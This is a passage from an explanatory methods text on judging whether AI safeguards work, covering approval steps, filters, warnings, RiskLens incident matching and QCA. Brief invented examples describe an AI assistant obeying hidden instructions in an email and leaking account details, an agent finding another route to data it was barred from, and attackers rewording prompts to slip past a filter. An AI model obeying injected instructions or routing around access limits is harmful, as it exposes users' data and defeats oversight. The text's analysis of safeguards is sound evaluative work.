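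The studies describe 75 interventions. Many are safeguards in the sense used here, such as audits and ethics boards, while others are broader, such as publishing open data. Gagua and colleagues coded each by context, mechanism and outcome, and found that similar measures often had different results.

| Intervention | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Two studies with stronger regulation and capacity: organisations complied in advance, which supported accountability and fairness | One study of a fragmented organisation: the audit looked good to outsiders but did not secure accountability |
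| Training | Three studies: staff learned to interpret the AI system's output | Three studies: staff relied more on the AI system and oversight weakened |
| Ethics boards and new roles | A Finnish board brought several disciplines together and supported the use of anonymised data | The same board started too late to have much influence, and bodies elsewhere lacked power |
| Tools that explain the AI system's output | Four studies: the tools increased public trust | Four studies, three of them the same: people could see more but did not understand more |

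Gagua and colleagues call the poor result for audits "symbolic compliance", meaning that an organisation meets the requirement in form only. Impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a system's likely effects, also moved towards symbolic compliance. They improved transparency and privacy while a system was being designed, but these gains eroded once it was in use because the organisations put documentation ahead of action.

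An organisation that relies on human review might train its reviewers to catch more of the AI system's errors, and end up with reviewers who defer to the system. Gagua and colleagues suggest that this happens when the training isn't adapted to what staff can do locally. They also found a case in which staff had better-defined roles and training strengthened their professional judgement.

This evidence is thin because the contrast between real and symbolic audits rests on three studies, which differ in country and type of organisation as well as in regulation. Gagua and colleagues write that the source studies rarely stated mechanisms, so the team often had to infer them and sometimes couldn't tell whether a passage described a context or a mechanism. They acknowledge that unmeasured factors may have influenced both the interventions and the outcomes, and they offer plausible explanations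 rather than definite causal claims.

"Symbolic compliance" is also a weak explanation, because saying that an audit failed through symbolic compliance is close to saying that it failed. A testable mechanism would explain why staff complied only in form. Perhaps nobody asked them about the audit's findings, or the auditors described problems that staff had no power to fix. Interviews or meeting records could distinguish between these.

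### Testing a mechanism by experiment

Gagua and colleagues found that tools that explained an AI system's output sometimes increased trust without increasing understanding. One theory is that such explanations help people notice when the system is wrong. A rival theory is that they make people trust it more whether it is right or wrong. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, found many studies in which doctors' trust rose when a system provided explanations. Those studies alone can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

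Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the first theory in a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 US clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which showed the biased model focusing on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. Jabbour expected these clinicians to notice the problem and ignore the prediction.

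| Clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from the biased advice. This is strong evidence against the theory that showing people a flaw is enough to make them reject the advice, at least for explanations of this kind. The result doesn't show whether the clinicians didn't look at the explanations, didn't understand them, or understood them and followed the advice anyway.

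Researchers can investigate the first possibility by tracking eye movements, as *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* did with doctors who received safe and unsafe AI advice. But gaze is an imperfect measure of thought. The explanations in that study included graphics and text, and text takes longer to read whether or not it is useful.

Jabbour's team collected its data between April 2022 and January 2023, in an online survey rather than on a ward, and clinicians have had far more contact with AI since then. But later work still doesn't support the theory. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase was not statistically significant. The review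 of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, described in the previous section, also found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together.

A warning is a simpler safeguard. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 pictures but was wrong every time about one mixture of colours. The researchers then had people continue without the AI to see whether they would repeat its mistake.

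| Experiment | What people were told | Errors on the misleading mixture, with AI | The same, after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of the advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
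| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Warned users adopted less of the AI system's bias in all three experiments, but the strength of the evidence varies. It is strongest in the second experiment, where the warned and unwarned groups differed significantly overall. In the first, they differed significantly only in the second half of the assisted phase. In the third, they didn't differ significantly in either phase. Vicente and Matute infer a benefit there because, once the AI system was off, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while the warned group did not. This is weak support, because the warned group's error rate of 15% wasn't clearly different from that of either other group.

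People may follow advice they have reason to doubt, and a warning may make them readier to act on their own judgement even if it tells them nothing new. In the first experiment, the students who had heard nothing about accuracy followed the bad advice most often, although their estimate of the error rate, 22%, was closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates. In the second, 82% of the unwarned users said they had noticed errors. The researchers asked for these estimates only at the end, however, so some people may have noticed the errors too late.

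Pawson and colleagues are sceptical of randomised trials of complex programmes, arguing that a trial's design removes the factors that would explain its result. Bonell and colleagues reject this view, although they agree that evaluators should ask how, why and for whom a programme works. The studies above support Bonell and colleagues. Jabbour's trial tested a proposed mechanism by giving people exactly the information that should have triggered it, and Vicente and Matute learned more by asking people what they had noticed as well as counting their errors.

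### Do filters and access limits have mechanisms of this kind?

Pawson and Tilley developed their approach for social programmes. *Mechanisms, contexts and points of contention*, a 2018 paper, observes that their definition restricts mechanisms to people's thinking and the things around them that change it. But a coding agent without the password to a customer database can't delete the customers' records, regardless of what anyone thinks. Engineers can learn more about such a limit by trying to get around it in a test than by comparing descriptions from twenty companies. Wong and colleagues themselves consider realist synthesis less suitable for finding the average effect of a simple measure in a narrow range of conditions.

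Even a technical safeguard can succeed or fail because of how people respond to it. An engineer who is tired of fetching data for the agent might paste the password into a project file. Staff might loosen a filter after receiving too many complaints about it. The agent may also find another route to the data, so investigators need a record of what it tried.

Attackers respond too. Suppose a chatbot provider announces a new filter against instructions for explosives. Some attackers may give up, which is deterrence. Others may move to a rival's chatbot, which is displacement, and others may look for wording that the filter misses, which is adaptation. Each response would leave a different pattern:

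| Attackers' response | Attempts at this provider | Attempts at other providers | Share of attempts that succeed at this provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fall | No change | Falls when the filter starts, then stays low |
| Displacement | Fall | Rise | Falls when the filter starts, then stays low |
| Adaptation | Little change | Little change | Falls when the filter starts, then rises again |

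A provider that looks only at its own logs can't tell whether a filter deterred people or displaced them to another provider. In an invented example, a provider receives 1,000 attempts a month before adding a filter, and 10% succeed, so 100 people get dangerous instructions. With the filter, it receives 400 attempts and 2% succeed, so 8 people get them. The provider could report a 92% fall. But if 500 of the missing attempts went to a rival where 10% succeed, another 50 people got instructions there, and the total fell by only 42%, from 100 to 58.

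The date of a report matters because attackers adapt to safeguards. Pawson and colleagues point out that programmes can change the conditions that made them work, for example when criminals learn about a new crime-prevention device and change their behaviour. A result from a filter's first month may therefore overstate its effect a year later. If researchers combine early reports from some providers with late reports from others, they may mistake attackers' learning for a difference between the filters.

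### Objections to realist synthesis

Critics can object that researchers choose the explanation after seeing the outcome, coding an organisation's response to an audit as real compliance if the audit worked and as symbolic if it failed. Pawson and colleagues advise against fixing the question and purpose in a published protocol before a review begins. This makes the problem worse because readers can't check which theories came first. Realists reply that researchers should improve their explanations as evidence comes in, then look for new evidence to test them. Wong and colleagues also require researchers to report and justify any changes to the original plan.

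That reply is convincing only if the researchers test a theory on different evidence from the evidence that suggested it. They could build their configurations from half of the deployment reports, record what they expect to find in the other half, and only then read those reports. They could still revise the theory afterwards.

Two people may also code the same report differently. Dalkin and colleagues had this problem in their own study of end-of-life care at 14 doctors' practices. All 14 practices had fewer patients with other illnesses than with cancer on their palliative care registers. The researchers couldn't decide whether the relevant context was the unpredictable course of the other illnesses, the care homes where many of these patients lived, or the register itself.

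They solved this by separating resources from reasoning. The register was the resource, the unpredictable illness was the context, and doctors' anxiety about registering such patients was the reasoning. The distinction is useful, but one successful example doesn't show that independent coders would agree more often if they used it. By comparison, Naranjo's scale for drug reactions was tested with six raters.

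Pawson and colleagues accept that a realist review is not reproducible in the way a conventional Cochrane review is, and they ask researchers to make their reasoning explicit so that readers can judge it. In practice, the quality is uneven. When Wong and colleagues examined 37 published realist syntheses, the most common weakness was that researchers hadn't engaged properly with the method's own principles of explanation. As of September 2025, when *A protocol to develop a Quality Assessment Tool for Realist Synthesis (QUATRES)* appeared, researchers were still working on a tool to assess quality.

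The most serious objection is that a realist theory can fit any result. When a safeguard fails, researchers can nearly always find something unusual about the place and call it the context. Dalkin and colleagues suggest that a mechanism often works like a dimmer rather than an on/off switch. That is probably true of human attention, but it also lets researchers explain any disappointing result by saying the mechanism was only weakly active.

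Realists reply that they test rival theories against each other, and that their theories should be close enough to observable data for evidence to contradict them. Whether a theory meets this standard depends on how its proponents state it. No evidence could contradict "Approval steps work where the culture supports them" if researchers judge the culture by whether the step worked. The revised theory about pharmacists is testable because researchers can measure how much time and authority pharmacists have, and how many records they open, without knowing how many wrong doses got through. The theory would be wrong if pharmacists with six minutes per order and the authority to hold it opened nearly every record and still missed most of the wrong doses.

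## When does a past case tell us about a new one?

The theory about pharmacists describes hospitals, but other organisations have to make similar decisions. Suppose a care home manager must decide by Friday whether a nurse should approve every medication order that an AI system drafts. Nobody has run a trial in a care home, and there are too few hospital reports to average. The manager would probably ask who has tried something similar and what happened. Case-based reasoning is a methodical way to do this, but it only helps if the manager can tell which similarities matter.

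### The four steps

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe how computer programs reason from cases in a cycle of four steps, which people can follow too:

1. *Retrieve* the past case or cases most similar to the new one. The manager finds the report from North, the invented hospital where pharmacists stopped 40 of 50 wrong doses.
2. *Reuse* the solution, by copying or adapting it. The care home has no pharmacist, so the manager gives the job to a nurse and has the screen show the dose limit for each drug.
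3. *Revise* the solution after trying it. The nurses notice wrong doses but can't reach a doctor at night, so the manager lets them hold an order until morning.
4. *Retain* whatever may be useful later, including what went wrong and why.

The first step depends on what counts as similar. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a doctor who is reminded of a patient from two weeks earlier. The memory is useful if the patients share important symptoms, but not if they share only a hair colour. A program needs little knowledge of the field to compare the surface features of two cases, but it needs general knowledge to explain why a match matters. CASEY, an early program for diagnosing heart failure, stored a causal explanation with each diagnosis. It searched mainly by the causal states in those explanations and used the observed symptoms as a secondary guide.

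The third step can take a long time. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and Aamodt and Plaza say a program has to mark the case as unevaluated until then. A safeguard against a rare disaster might stay unevaluated for years. If a library doesn't mark such cases, a manager may assume that a safeguard works because it is widely used.

### How lawyers compare cases

Lawyers have long argued from past cases, and researchers have written programs that do the same. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) presents HYPO, a program for US trade secret law, in which one company typically sues another for taking its confidential information. HYPO compares cases along "dimensions", which are legally relevant aspects such as how many outsiders the suing company had already told.

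Everyday similarity would be a poor guide to which past cases are relevant. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* describes a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, a coffee urn and a car as relevantly alike, though they had little in common except a hidden danger.

HYPO builds an argument in three steps, which Ashley and Rissland illustrate with a real dispute. Crown Industries accused Kawneer of copying its power pack for automatic doors. Crown had already disclosed its alleged secrets to a few outsiders.

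| Step | Argument |
|---|---|
| Cite a precedent for Kawneer | In *Midland-Ross*, the company that had disclosed its secrets to outsiders lost. |
| Respond for Crown | *Midland-Ross* involved 100 outsiders, far more than Crown told. In *Data General*, the company won despite telling 6,000. |
| Rebut for Kawneer | The outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secrets. Crown's had not. |

The second and third steps distinguish a precedent, which means they point out a difference that is a reason not to follow it. HYPO also varies the facts to test which changes would alter the argument. If Crown's outsiders had promised to keep quiet, *Data General* would be the closest precedent and Crown's position would be much stronger.

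The care home's manager could argue in the same way, citing North's success as a precedent for approval. A sceptic could respond that North's pharmacists had the power to hold an order, and point to Coast, the invented hospital where pharmacists without that power noticed 40 wrong doses but stopped only 8. The manager could answer by giving the nurses that power from the start. Even if this doesn't settle the question, the manager has learned that the safeguard probably depends on staff being able to hold an order.

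Comparing whole cases can exaggerate the importance of a difference between them. In *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, Bench-Capon (2021) discusses an example in which one defendant obtained a secret by bribery and another by deception. The difference doesn't matter because both used improper means, which nobody disputes. Bench-Capon therefore compares cases issue by issue, which also lets a lawyer use part of a precedent. For an approval step, the issues might be whether the reviewer notices an error and whether they can stop it. Coast is then a good precedent on the first issue, even though its check failed overall.

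Bench-Capon also explains that the absence of a factor favouring one side is not generally a reason to decide for the other. CATO, a successor to HYPO, has one factor for a company that took security measures and a separate one for a company that took none, and a case may have neither. Anyone who codes deployment reports needs a similar rule. If a report doesn't mention whether reviewers could hold an order, the coder should record that as unknown.

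The comparison with law is limited. Courts are supposed to follow precedent, so a past decision is itself a reason to decide the next case the same way. A past success with nurses doesn't make the next nurse notice an error. Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that when several rules fit the same precedents equally well, judges choose between them by considering justice or policy. The manager can't use those considerations to choose between two explanations of North's success that fit the reports equally well, and needs evidence that distinguishes them.

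### Scoring a safeguard by its record

HYPO produces arguments for both sides, but the manager needs a decision. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, propose a rule that scores each possible act by how well it turned out in similar cases:

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

Here p is the new problem and q is a past problem in which someone chose act a, with result r. The similarity s runs from 0 to 1. The value u is positive if the result was satisfactory and negative if not. The sum covers every remembered case in which someone chose a, and the decision-maker picks the act with the highest total.

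Suppose the care home's manager knows of three cases and is choosing between an approval step and an automatic limit that blocks high doses.

| Past case (invented) | Safeguard | Similarity | Result | Similarity × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Approval | 0.6 | +4 | 2.4 |
| Clinic | Approval | 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 |
| Pharmacy | Dose limit | 0.6 | +5 | 3.0 |

Approval scores 3.4 and the dose limit 3.0, so the rule recommends approval, even though the best single result came from the dose limit. Approval scores higher because two sites tried it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* also gives an averaged version, which divides each total by the sum of the similarities. Approval then scores 3.4 ÷ 1.1 = 3.1 and the dose limit 3.0 ÷ 0.6 = 5, which reverses the recommendation. But when an option has been tried only once, the average doesn't reflect how remote that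 case is. If the pharmacy's similarity were only 0.01, the dose limit would still score 5.

The choice of zero also matters. A manager with higher standards might subtract 2 from every result. Under the original rule, approval would then score 1.2 and the dose limit 1.8. Gilboa and Schmeidler treat the zero point as an aspiration level, the standard a result must meet to count as satisfactory, and they expect it to change with experience.

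The larger problem for judging safeguards is that u measures the outcome, not the safeguard's contribution to it. A clinic that rarely had wrong doses before it introduced approval will look like a success afterwards, even if approval made no difference. To score the safeguard itself, the manager would have to replace each result with the safeguard's effect, which requires knowing what would have happened without it. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow for hypothetical cases. In their example, a driver takes road A to the airport, arrives on time and learns that road B was closed. The driver can then reason as if there were a second case, in which taking road B led to a late arrival. An engineer can create a similar case for a chatbot's filter by replaying logged prompts with the filter off, which provides better evidence than imagining the result.

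The same act can also mean different things in different places. In *Act Similarity in CBDT*, Gilboa and Schmeidler note that driving on the left in New York is like driving on the right in London, since both put the driver on the wrong side of the road. They therefore suggest measuring similarity between pairs, each made up of a problem and an act. By that measure, a signature at Coast, where pharmacists can't hold an order, may be more like a suggestion box than a signature at North.

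### Finding similar incidents with RiskLens

With thousands of cases, nobody can judge every similarity by hand. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that ranks past AI incidents by their relevance to a new product. The system draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public incident collection, and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products.

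GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, reads each description and assigns one value to each of eight features, such as "healthcare" for the application domain. RiskLens then scores each pair of a product and an incident:

score = σ(Σ βᵢmᵢ + β_text × text similarity + b)

For each feature i, mᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for that feature and 0 otherwise, and βᵢ is the feature's weight. Text similarity measures how close the two descriptions are in meaning, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. An incident that scores 0.50 when the technology differs would score 0.76 if the technology matched and nothing else changed.

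To learn the weights, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 50,000 pairs from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including contextual relevance and factual accuracy. They averaged the six ratings, fitted the model to 40,000 of the pairs and used the other 10,000 to check it. One criterion was whether the application domains matched, so the ratings favoured incidents from the same industry by design.

Tang and colleagues then compared RiskLens with a baseline that ranks incidents only by the similarity of their descriptions. For each of 50 products that they hadn't used in training, they paired the two systems' top five incidents. They removed four pairs in which both systems had chosen the same incident, which left 246. They had GPT-4o judge which incident in each pair was more relevant to the product's risks, without telling it which system had chosen which. In a second test, they used 150 products from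 November 2024 to June 2026, all later than the training data, and compared only each system's top choice.

They also watched 21 people with experience of AI use the system. Each participant drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, looked at the incidents RiskLens recommended, and revised the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, but there was no control group, so a second attempt might have improved the plans even without RiskLens. Their comments were more informative than their ratings. One participant said that an incident about using personal data wouldn't really apply to a company that already had informed consent. Tang and colleagues used such comments to derive 13 more features, including existing safeguards. They then retrained the model and repeated the comparison with new judging criteria that also came from the participants.

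| Test | Pairs | GPT-4o preferred RiskLens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 50 products | 246 | 212 (86.2%) |
| Original model, 150 later products | 150 | 128 (85.3%) |
| Expanded model, new criteria | 245 | 224 (91.4%) |

The rise from 86.2% to 91.4% doesn't show that the new features improved the recommendations. The judging criteria changed at the same time, in favour of what the new features describe, and a difference of this size could also be due to chance.

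GPT-4o also had two roles. It supplied the ratings that RiskLens learned to reproduce, and then it judged whether RiskLens had chosen well. A system trained to imitate a judge's ratings should do well with that judge. To check for this, one researcher judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified the judgements. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.71 (kappa corrects for agreement by luck, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). Even if GPT-4o had wrongly favoured RiskLens in every disagreement, the researchers would still have preferred RiskLens in about 72% of pairs. The sample is small and the raters had built the system, but RiskLens's advantage over the baseline is probably real.

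RiskLens's advantage over the baseline is in finding incidents that seem relevant. None of the tests measured whether a product later caused the kind of harm in the recommended incidents. To measure that, researchers could rank incidents for products launched in 2024, then check whether the harms those products later caused were more like the incidents RiskLens chose than the ones the baseline chose.

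### Surface similarity and shared mechanisms

Gilboa and Schmeidler open their book with a passage from the philosopher David Hume that includes the sentence "From causes which appear similar we expect similar effects." But cases that appear similar may differ in ways that change the effect. A past case supports a causal conclusion about a new one only if the two share the features that the causal mechanism depends on and nothing else in the new case interferes with that mechanism.

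Two invented banks give their staff the same AI assistant, with the same filter on its replies. At both, the assistant reveals customers' account details to someone who shouldn't see them. At the first bank, an outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, which the assistant follows. The bank adds a second filter that removes such instructions, and the leaks stop. At the second bank, an employee asks an ordinary question, and the assistant answers from a folder that the bank forgot to restrict. The two leaks involve the same technology, industry, users and harm, but the second bank needs to restrict the folder. The first bank's new filter wouldn't help there, because the leak didn't involve hidden instructions.

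We can now compare City, the invented hospital where each pharmacist signs 200 orders an hour, with an invented software team in which one engineer approves 300 AI-written code changes a day. A wrong dose has little in common with a faulty payment page, but in both places approving takes one click, objecting takes several minutes, and the reviewer doesn't have several minutes. If lack of time made signing routine at City, it has probably made the engineer's approval routine too. The team can test this by checking how many changes the engineer opens before approving them. If the engineer opens nearly all of them, the team shouldn't rely on the comparison.

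RiskLens would probably rank these pairs the wrong way round for this purpose. The two banks match on all eight original features, which adds 6.6 to the total inside the formula. The hospital and the software team might match only on technology type and model class, which adds 1.8. The expanded model does include the failure mechanism, but gives it less weight than several surface features:

| Feature | Original weight | Expanded weight |
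|---|---|---|
| Deployment setting | 0.859 | 0.839 |
| Application domain | 1.058 | 0.823 |
| Technology type | 1.178 | 0.791 |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | 0.774 |
| Harm categories | – | 0.561 |
| Mitigation cost | – | 0.498 |
| Target user group | 0.650 | 0.469 |
| Output type | 0.762 | 0.405 |
| Interaction modality (such as voice or text) | 0.489 | 0.369 |
| Failure mechanism | – | 0.356 |
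| Mitigation feasibility | – | 0.341 |
| Regulatory regimes | – | 0.254 |
| Model class | 0.632 | 0.220 |
| Safeguards present | – | 0.206 |
| Seven other new features | – | 0.006 to 0.193 |

These weights describe what made GPT-4o rate an incident as relevant, not what causes harm. A product that hasn't failed yet has no failure mechanism to record, so GPT-4o has to guess one. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the problem for safeguards, writing that recording a safeguard's presence "does not fully express whether that safeguard interrupts a particular failure mechanism".

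RiskLens can still find useful cases in other fields. For Fryda, a digital wallet, it recommended an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. The baseline recommended a dispute about the images Adobe used to train its Firefly image generator. GPT-4o chose the Character AI incident because a wallet also holds sensitive information. That is a good reason for Fryda's engineers to check how they keep accounts separate. But the similarity is in the possible harm, and the engineers would need to know why Character AI's users could see each other's conversations before they could tell whether the same thing might happen at Fryda.

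Any doubt about the original case carries over to the new one, even when the two match well. In the earlier example of a chatbot provider's filter, the investigator put the probability that the filter caused most of the fall in dangerous replies at 89%. If a second provider is 70% sure that its own users send the same kinds of prompt, and the two judgements are independent, the probability that both are right is 0.89 × 0.7, or about 62%.

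To learn which features of a case matter, we need experiments, a trace of what happened inside each case, or a theory that has passed a test on other cases. Case-based reasoning can't supply this knowledge. Ashley and Rissland recommend the method for fields without a strong causal model, but those are also the fields where people find it hardest to tell deep similarities from superficial ones. Lawyers can partly avoid this difficulty because earlier courts have stated which facts they relied on. Few deployment reports state which facts determined whether a safeguard worked.

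### Libraries that hold only failures

Aamodt and Plaza want a library to keep both successes and failures, but public incident collections hold almost only failures. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule shows how badly this can distort a decision. Suppose the care home's manager finds only these three cases:

| Past failure (invented) | Safeguard | Similarity | Result | Similarity × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
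| Hospital | Approval | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
| Clinic | Approval | 0.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Pharmacy | Dose limit | 0.6 | −4 | −2.4 |

Approval scores −2.7 and the dose limit −2.4. Approval ranks last, although its failures were milder, because it has two of them, and a widely used safeguard tends to accumulate more failures than a rare one. Any safeguard that nobody has reported on scores zero, which is higher than both. Having no safeguard at all also scores zero if the library contains no case of it. The averaged version would rank approval above the dose limit, but both would still rank below an untried option.

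Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves find it implausible to give every untried act a score of zero, and they let the results of similar acts count toward a new act's score. But if a library records only failures, a new safeguard's score would reflect only the failures of similar safeguards.

HYPO would have a similar problem because it needs precedents won by each side. If the library held only cases where approval failed, the program could find a precedent against approval but none in favour.

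A library of failures is still useful for finding out what might go wrong, which is the purpose of RiskLens. If a safeguard failed to prevent a past incident, the developers of a new product that relies on it should want to know, although they can't use the incident to estimate how often the safeguard works.

### Few cases and a deadline

Despite these weaknesses, case-based reasoning can be the best method available when someone has to decide soon. HYPO worked with 33 cases, while Bench-Capon estimates that a statistical method for separating the two sides would have needed hundreds or even thousands.

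Gilboa and Schmeidler recommend their approach for unfamiliar problems in which people can't list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. Their example is a couple hiring a nanny. The couple can't foresee every way a candidate might disappoint them, but they can ask previous employers and give more weight to those whose children and homes resemble their own. A manager choosing a safeguard for a new kind of AI agent is in much the same position. Gilboa and Schmeidler consider conventional probability calculations more suitable for a decision that recurs often and leaves good records.

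Engineers have used the method successfully for problems without a general theory. Aamodt and Plaza describe a system at Lockheed that helped staff decide which aircraft parts to heat together in a large oven. Only a few experienced people knew how to do this well, so the system stored their past successes and failures for others to use. It went into regular use in 1990. Such a system can improve quickly because staff see how each load turns out. The care home may go months without a serious error, and the manager won't know whether the nurses prevented one.

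The manager can partly make up for this by checking the mechanism instead of waiting for the outcome. If the comparison with North is sound, the nurses should open most patients' records and hold some orders that a doctor then corrects. The manager could write down both predictions before the nurses start, and the care home can check them within a month by counting the opened records and corrected orders. If the nurses open few records, the manager has a reason to reduce their workload or choose a different safeguard before anyone is hurt.

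## What do the three methods conclude from the same reports?

The care home's manager had only a few cases to reason from, but the five organisations in the invented meta-analysis all measured the effect of their approval step. An analyst can therefore apply all three methods to the same reports and compare the answers. The pooled risk ratio was 0.49, so approval roughly halved errors on average. Suppose the reports also describe the reviewers' working conditions, which are invented too.

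| Site (invented) | Risk ratio | Do reviewers have enough time? | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital prescribing | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Bank payments | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| Code release | 0.41 | Yes | Yes |
| Customer refunds | 0.90 | No | Yes |
| Benefits office | 1.22 | No | No |

A sixth organisation, an insurer, wants its staff to approve the claim decisions that its AI system drafts. Without this check, 10% of the drafts lead to a wrong payment. The staff will be able to refuse any draft but will have time to check only one claim in five.

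An analyst who relies on the meta-analysis multiplies 10% by 0.49 and predicts that 4.9% of claims will still go wrong. The prediction interval for the risk ratio, 0.05 to 4.5, gives a range of 0.5% to 45%. This calculation ignores the last two columns of the table, so the answer would be the same even if the insurer's staff had an hour for every claim. Hardly any result at the insurer could contradict such a wide interval. The average risk ratio would look wrong if a larger and less selective set of sites gave an average well outside 0.25 to 0.94.

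The analyst could add time as a moderator. The average risk ratio is 0.29 at the three sites where reviewers have time and 1.05 at the two where they don't, and τ², the variance of the true effects, falls from 0.53 to 0.06. Time therefore appears to explain nearly all of the variation between sites, but any other feature that divides the sites in the same way would give the same figures.

In a realist synthesis, researchers would start from a theory, such as that having to approve makes reviewers look for errors and stop them if they have the time and authority. Suppose the hospital's logs show that pharmacists opened nearly every patient's record, while the refunds staff told an interviewer that they approve requests in batches. Both accounts fit the theory. The researchers would tell the insurer to expect little from approval until its staff have more time, but they couldn't say how little.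 They would be wrong if reviewers with a few seconds per case caught most errors, or if errors decreased at a site where reviewers never opened the files.

Realists can also end up explaining effects that are not real. The benefits office's risk ratio was 1.22, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.81, so there may have been no increase. A realist might still explain it by suggesting that caseworkers stopped checking the drafts because a colleague would sign them.

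With case-based reasoning, the answer depends on the choice of precedent. The bank is the obvious one, since both organisations handle payments in the financial industry, and its risk ratio of 0.30 implies 3% wrong payments at the insurer. The refunds desk matches the reviewers' conditions better and implies 9%. Either way, the analyst ignores most of the other sites. A bad result at the insurer would count against the bank as a precedent, but it wouldn't show whether the two organisations differed in some important way or the bank had been lucky.

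| | Meta-analysis | Realist synthesis | Case-based reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How large is the effect on average, and how much does it vary? | Why does the safeguard work in some conditions and fail in others? | What do similar past deployments suggest for this one? |
| Data needed | The same effect from every site, with standard errors | Accounts of what people did and in what conditions, plus outcomes | At least one well-described case with a known result |
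| Treatment of context | A source of variation, which analysts can examine if they have enough sites | Part of the explanation | The basis for choosing a precedent |
| Typical error | Applying the average to a site where the effect is different | Explaining a difference that is due to chance | Matching on features that don't affect the result |
| Form of conclusion | An average and a prediction interval | "In these conditions, expect this response and this outcome" | "Do what worked there, with these changes" |

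### The five sites as a truth table

The American social scientist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in 1987 as a middle way between close study of a few cases and statistics on many. Rubinson and Ragin (2025), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, consider it ideal for 10 to 50 cases, though researchers also use it with fewer. Researchers describe each case by an outcome and a set of conditions, which can be yes-or-no answers or degrees between 0 and 1. They then list every possible combination of conditions in a truth table. Two yes-or-no conditions give four rows, and each additional one doubles the number of rows.

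In the table, we count each of the five sites as a success if approval at least halved its errors.

| Enough time | Authority to refuse | Sites | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Hospital, bank, code release | Yes, at all three |
| No | Yes | Refunds | No |
| No | No | Benefits office | No |
| Yes | No | None | Unknown |

QCA software simplifies the table by comparing rows. If two rows have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition is irrelevant in that combination. The refunds desk and the benefits office both failed, and they differ only in that the refunds desk had authority, so the rule for failure is "not enough time".

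The rule for success is harder to settle. No site has reviewers with time but no authority, so the five reports can't show whether authority matters once reviewers have time. If time is enough, an organisation can hire more reviewers and leave the power to refuse with their managers, but if reviewers also need that power, most of the money spent on the extra reviewers will be wasted.

More sites would help only if some of them filled the empty row. *The Three Phases of Comparative Research Using QCA*, a set of Ragin's teaching slides, has the same gap in an example with 19 cases. All six cases with both strong unions and strong left-wing parties have generous welfare states, while the eight with strong unions alone and the five with neither do not. No case has strong left-wing parties without strong unions, so nobody can tell whether the parties would have been enough on their own.

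Researchers call an empty row a remainder, and they can treat it in several ways. If they assume nothing about it, they get the complex solution, which here is "time and authority". For the parsimonious solution, they let the software fill in whatever outcome makes the rule shortest. Here it would count time without authority as a success, which shortens the rule to "time". For the intermediate solution, researchers allow only the assumptions that fit their prior knowledge. Someone who expects authority to help would not assume success without it, and would keep "time and authority". Rubinson and Ragin often prefer the intermediate solution and recommend reporting the parsimonious one as well. For these sites, the choice between these two solutions depends entirely on what the researcher already believed.

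One good case from elsewhere could fill the gap. Pharmacists at Coast, the invented hospital where they had time but couldn't hold an order, stopped only 8 of 50 wrong doses. That supports "time and authority", although it is a single case.

The conclusion depends as much on the definition of success as on the empty row. If any reduction in errors counts, the refunds desk is a success, with a risk ratio of 0.90. All four sites with authority then succeed and the one without it fails, so the rule for success changes from "time and authority" to "authority". If approval has to remove two thirds of the errors, code release becomes a failure. The top row then contains two successes and a failure, which gives it a consistency of 0.67, below the 0.80 that Rubinson and Ragin treat as the minimum for organisations. They call such a row a contradiction and advise researchers to return to the cases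 to find out why they differ. They also want researchers to set thresholds from knowledge of the subject, but a researcher who has already seen the five risk ratios will find it hard not to choose a threshold that gives a neat answer.

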